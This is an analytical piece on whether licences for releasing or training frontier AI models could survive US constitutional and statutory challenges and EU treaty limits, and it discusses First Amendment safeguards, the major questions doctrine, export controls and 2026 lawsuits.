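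The kind of test also affects how easily a licence can be defended in court. If an authority checks whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen, it is testing what the model writes, and a court is more likely to call the rule a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. Checking whether the model can break into a computer network tests what it does, so a licence based on hacking ability would be easier to defend than one based on biology. A licence that used China's tests for political content would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

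A licensing law could survive strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful methods, and did not require proof that an attack was near. In January 2025 it upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market, but it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it used intermediate scrutiny. An article in The Nation (2025) called the decision very good news for AI regulation, but the law dealt with a foreign government's control of an app, and most model licences would not deal with foreign control.

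### How much room this leaves

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) finds that the First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree, but that this would not rule out a licence if Congress drafted it carefully. The publisher, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cautions that the subject is outside its expertise and calls the paper a starting point.

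Thorlin (2026) is less hopeful, concluding in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. This is compatible with Mark's position, since open weights are the hardest case and Mark has a carefully written new law in mind.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible because, although the protections would make an authority somewhat slower and less free to act, without them a single ruling that weights are speech could invalidate the whole system.

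### The safeguards a licence would need

The Supreme Court set out the main protections in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system for approving films before cinemas could show them. Applied to models, that case and later ones suggest the following:

- The law says what a developer has to show, precisely enough that an official can't refuse a licence on a vague idea of the public interest.
- The authority has to decide within a short, fixed period, and the law says what happens if it misses the deadline.
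- A developer can get a quick decision from a court, and the authority can hold the model back only briefly until then.
- If the case goes to court, the authority has to justify the refusal.
- The grounds for refusal concern dangerous abilities and never the opinions a model expresses, and the authority gives its reasons in writing.

The requirement that the authority justify a refusal conflicts with the usual idea of a licence, in which missing evidence counts against the applicant. A law could combine the two by requiring the developer to submit test results first and the authority to prove its case if it refuses. The Supreme Court has not always insisted that the authority justify a refusal, and three justices thought this unnecessary in a 1990 case about licences for sex shops and similar businesses.

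Deadlines are also a problem, because a dangerous model approved automatically when time runs out could do much more damage than a film that opens because the censor was slow. It would be safer to let the authority ask a judge for a short extension.

If a court found that the licence had nothing to do with content, the licence would need fewer of these protections. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without most of them, as long as the city had clear standards and applicants could go to court.

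Due process requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property or liberty. Mark adds that the law should therefore define when in a model's development the developer acquires a legal interest in it. Otherwise a company could spend billions on training and then have to argue about whether it was entitled to a hearing.

The American arrangement of 2026 would do badly on this list. The Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that nobody knows what made the withheld models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The FRONTIER Act would do better because it provides for a hearing, although its six-week wait for a court may be too long.

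### Why an agency would need a new statute

An American agency has only the powers Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, it needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in 2022, when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clause in the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity away from coal. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

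A licence for frontier models would surely count as a major question, and no existing statute clearly provides for one. Use licences have a much stronger legal basis, because the FDA already has authority over medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration over aircraft, whether or not they contain AI.

President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. The Act lets the government collect information from companies, which may be enough to make developers report large training runs, but it is a poor basis for forbidding the release of a model. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), President Trump's June order could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing either, because it invoked no statute that would support it.

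The major questions doctrine is still changing. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, describes the decision as fractured and the doctrine's future as far from settled. Nothing in the result suggests that courts would let a president base a licensing system on an old statute that does not mention licensing.

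A new statute should state plainly that the agency may refuse permission for training, publication or access, whichever Congress wants to control, and give the agency a standard for deciding. It could leave some tests and other details to the agency, but making rules is slow. The White House may review a major draft rule for up to 90 days, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final rule may need another 90 days of review. These steps can take eight months, on top of the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Congress would therefore probably need to allow a faster procedure for updating tests, while keeping the developer's right to challenge a decision.

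### How far export controls reach

Export-control law already contains a licence requirement, which is why the Commerce Department could act quickly against Anthropic in June. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department cited its rules on military intelligence users and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

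These powers are an incomplete basis for general licensing. They cover exports and access by foreigners, so a developer that could reliably check nationality could keep serving Americans. The regulations also exempt published software. According to the Harvard Law Review, this gave Anthropic a plausible defence, because the exemption covers software that is already widely available. The exemption is a larger problem for open weights, and *The Open Weight Paradox* compares the result to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online. The department could try to narrow the exemption, but the narrower rules would be close to those that Bernstein challenged.

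It is also unclear whether a foreigner who types questions into a chatbot receives an export, since the model never leaves the developer's computers. Decisions under this law are harder to challenge in court than others because Congress exempted most of them from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review, though constitutional claims remain possible.

### The lawsuits so far

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, brought the most direct challenge. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the June directive, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company employs Canadian engineers in Canada, so part of its staff would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality.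 The controls ended a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

Anthropic has sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, claiming violations of the First Amendment and administrative law, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports. A divided appeals panel in Washington later let the Pentagon exclude Claude, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. These cases are about what the government buys, so a win for either side would do little to settle whether the law allows a licence.

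Rules on how AI is used face lawsuits too. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts the case as the first victory for the department's AI litigation task force.

Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, considers the First Amendment questions the most important legal ones in AI, and asks who outside the labs could bring a case that raises them. A developer that depends on officials' goodwill may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June. The first real ruling may therefore come in a case brought by a customer, or by a researcher who wants to publish weights.

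### What EU law would allow

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that improve the internal market. That power has limits, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help trade between member states or fair competition.

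To require a licence to release a model under Article 114, lawmakers would have to show that national rules differ, or probably soon will, in ways that obstruct trade. This should not be hard if some countries start to require approval and others don't. Once they have shown this, they can also aim to protect health and safety. The EU has already used Article 114 to require prior approval for new types of car, novel foods and companies that offer crypto-asset services.

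A licence to train has a less secure legal basis, because a company might train a model only for its own use and never sell it. Lawmakers could argue that different national rules would distort where companies train models, or that training is the first step in making a product. They should avoid justifying the licence by citing espionage or military threats, since national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

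The licence would also have to be proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose and no stricter than necessary. The Court usually gives legislators wide discretion on complex technical matters and annuls a law only if it is manifestly inappropriate. Legislators may act before anyone has proved harm, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed on this basis, although scientists had not settled how dangerous it was to people.

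Companies could also invoke Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. It is one of the weaker rights in the Charter, and the Court has accepted many kinds of limits on it. Any limit must still have a clear basis in law, be proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. Developers would also have the right to go to court. The Charter protects expression and scientific research too, which is a good reason to exempt small research models.

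EU law would therefore probably allow lawmakers to require a licence to release the most capable models. They would find it hardest to show that the AI Act's existing duties and the Commission's power to withdraw a model, which it has not yet used, are not enough. They could argue this most strongly for open-weight models, which a withdrawal order can't recall. For a model that stays on its developer's computers, they would need evidence that serious harm could happen before the Commission could act.
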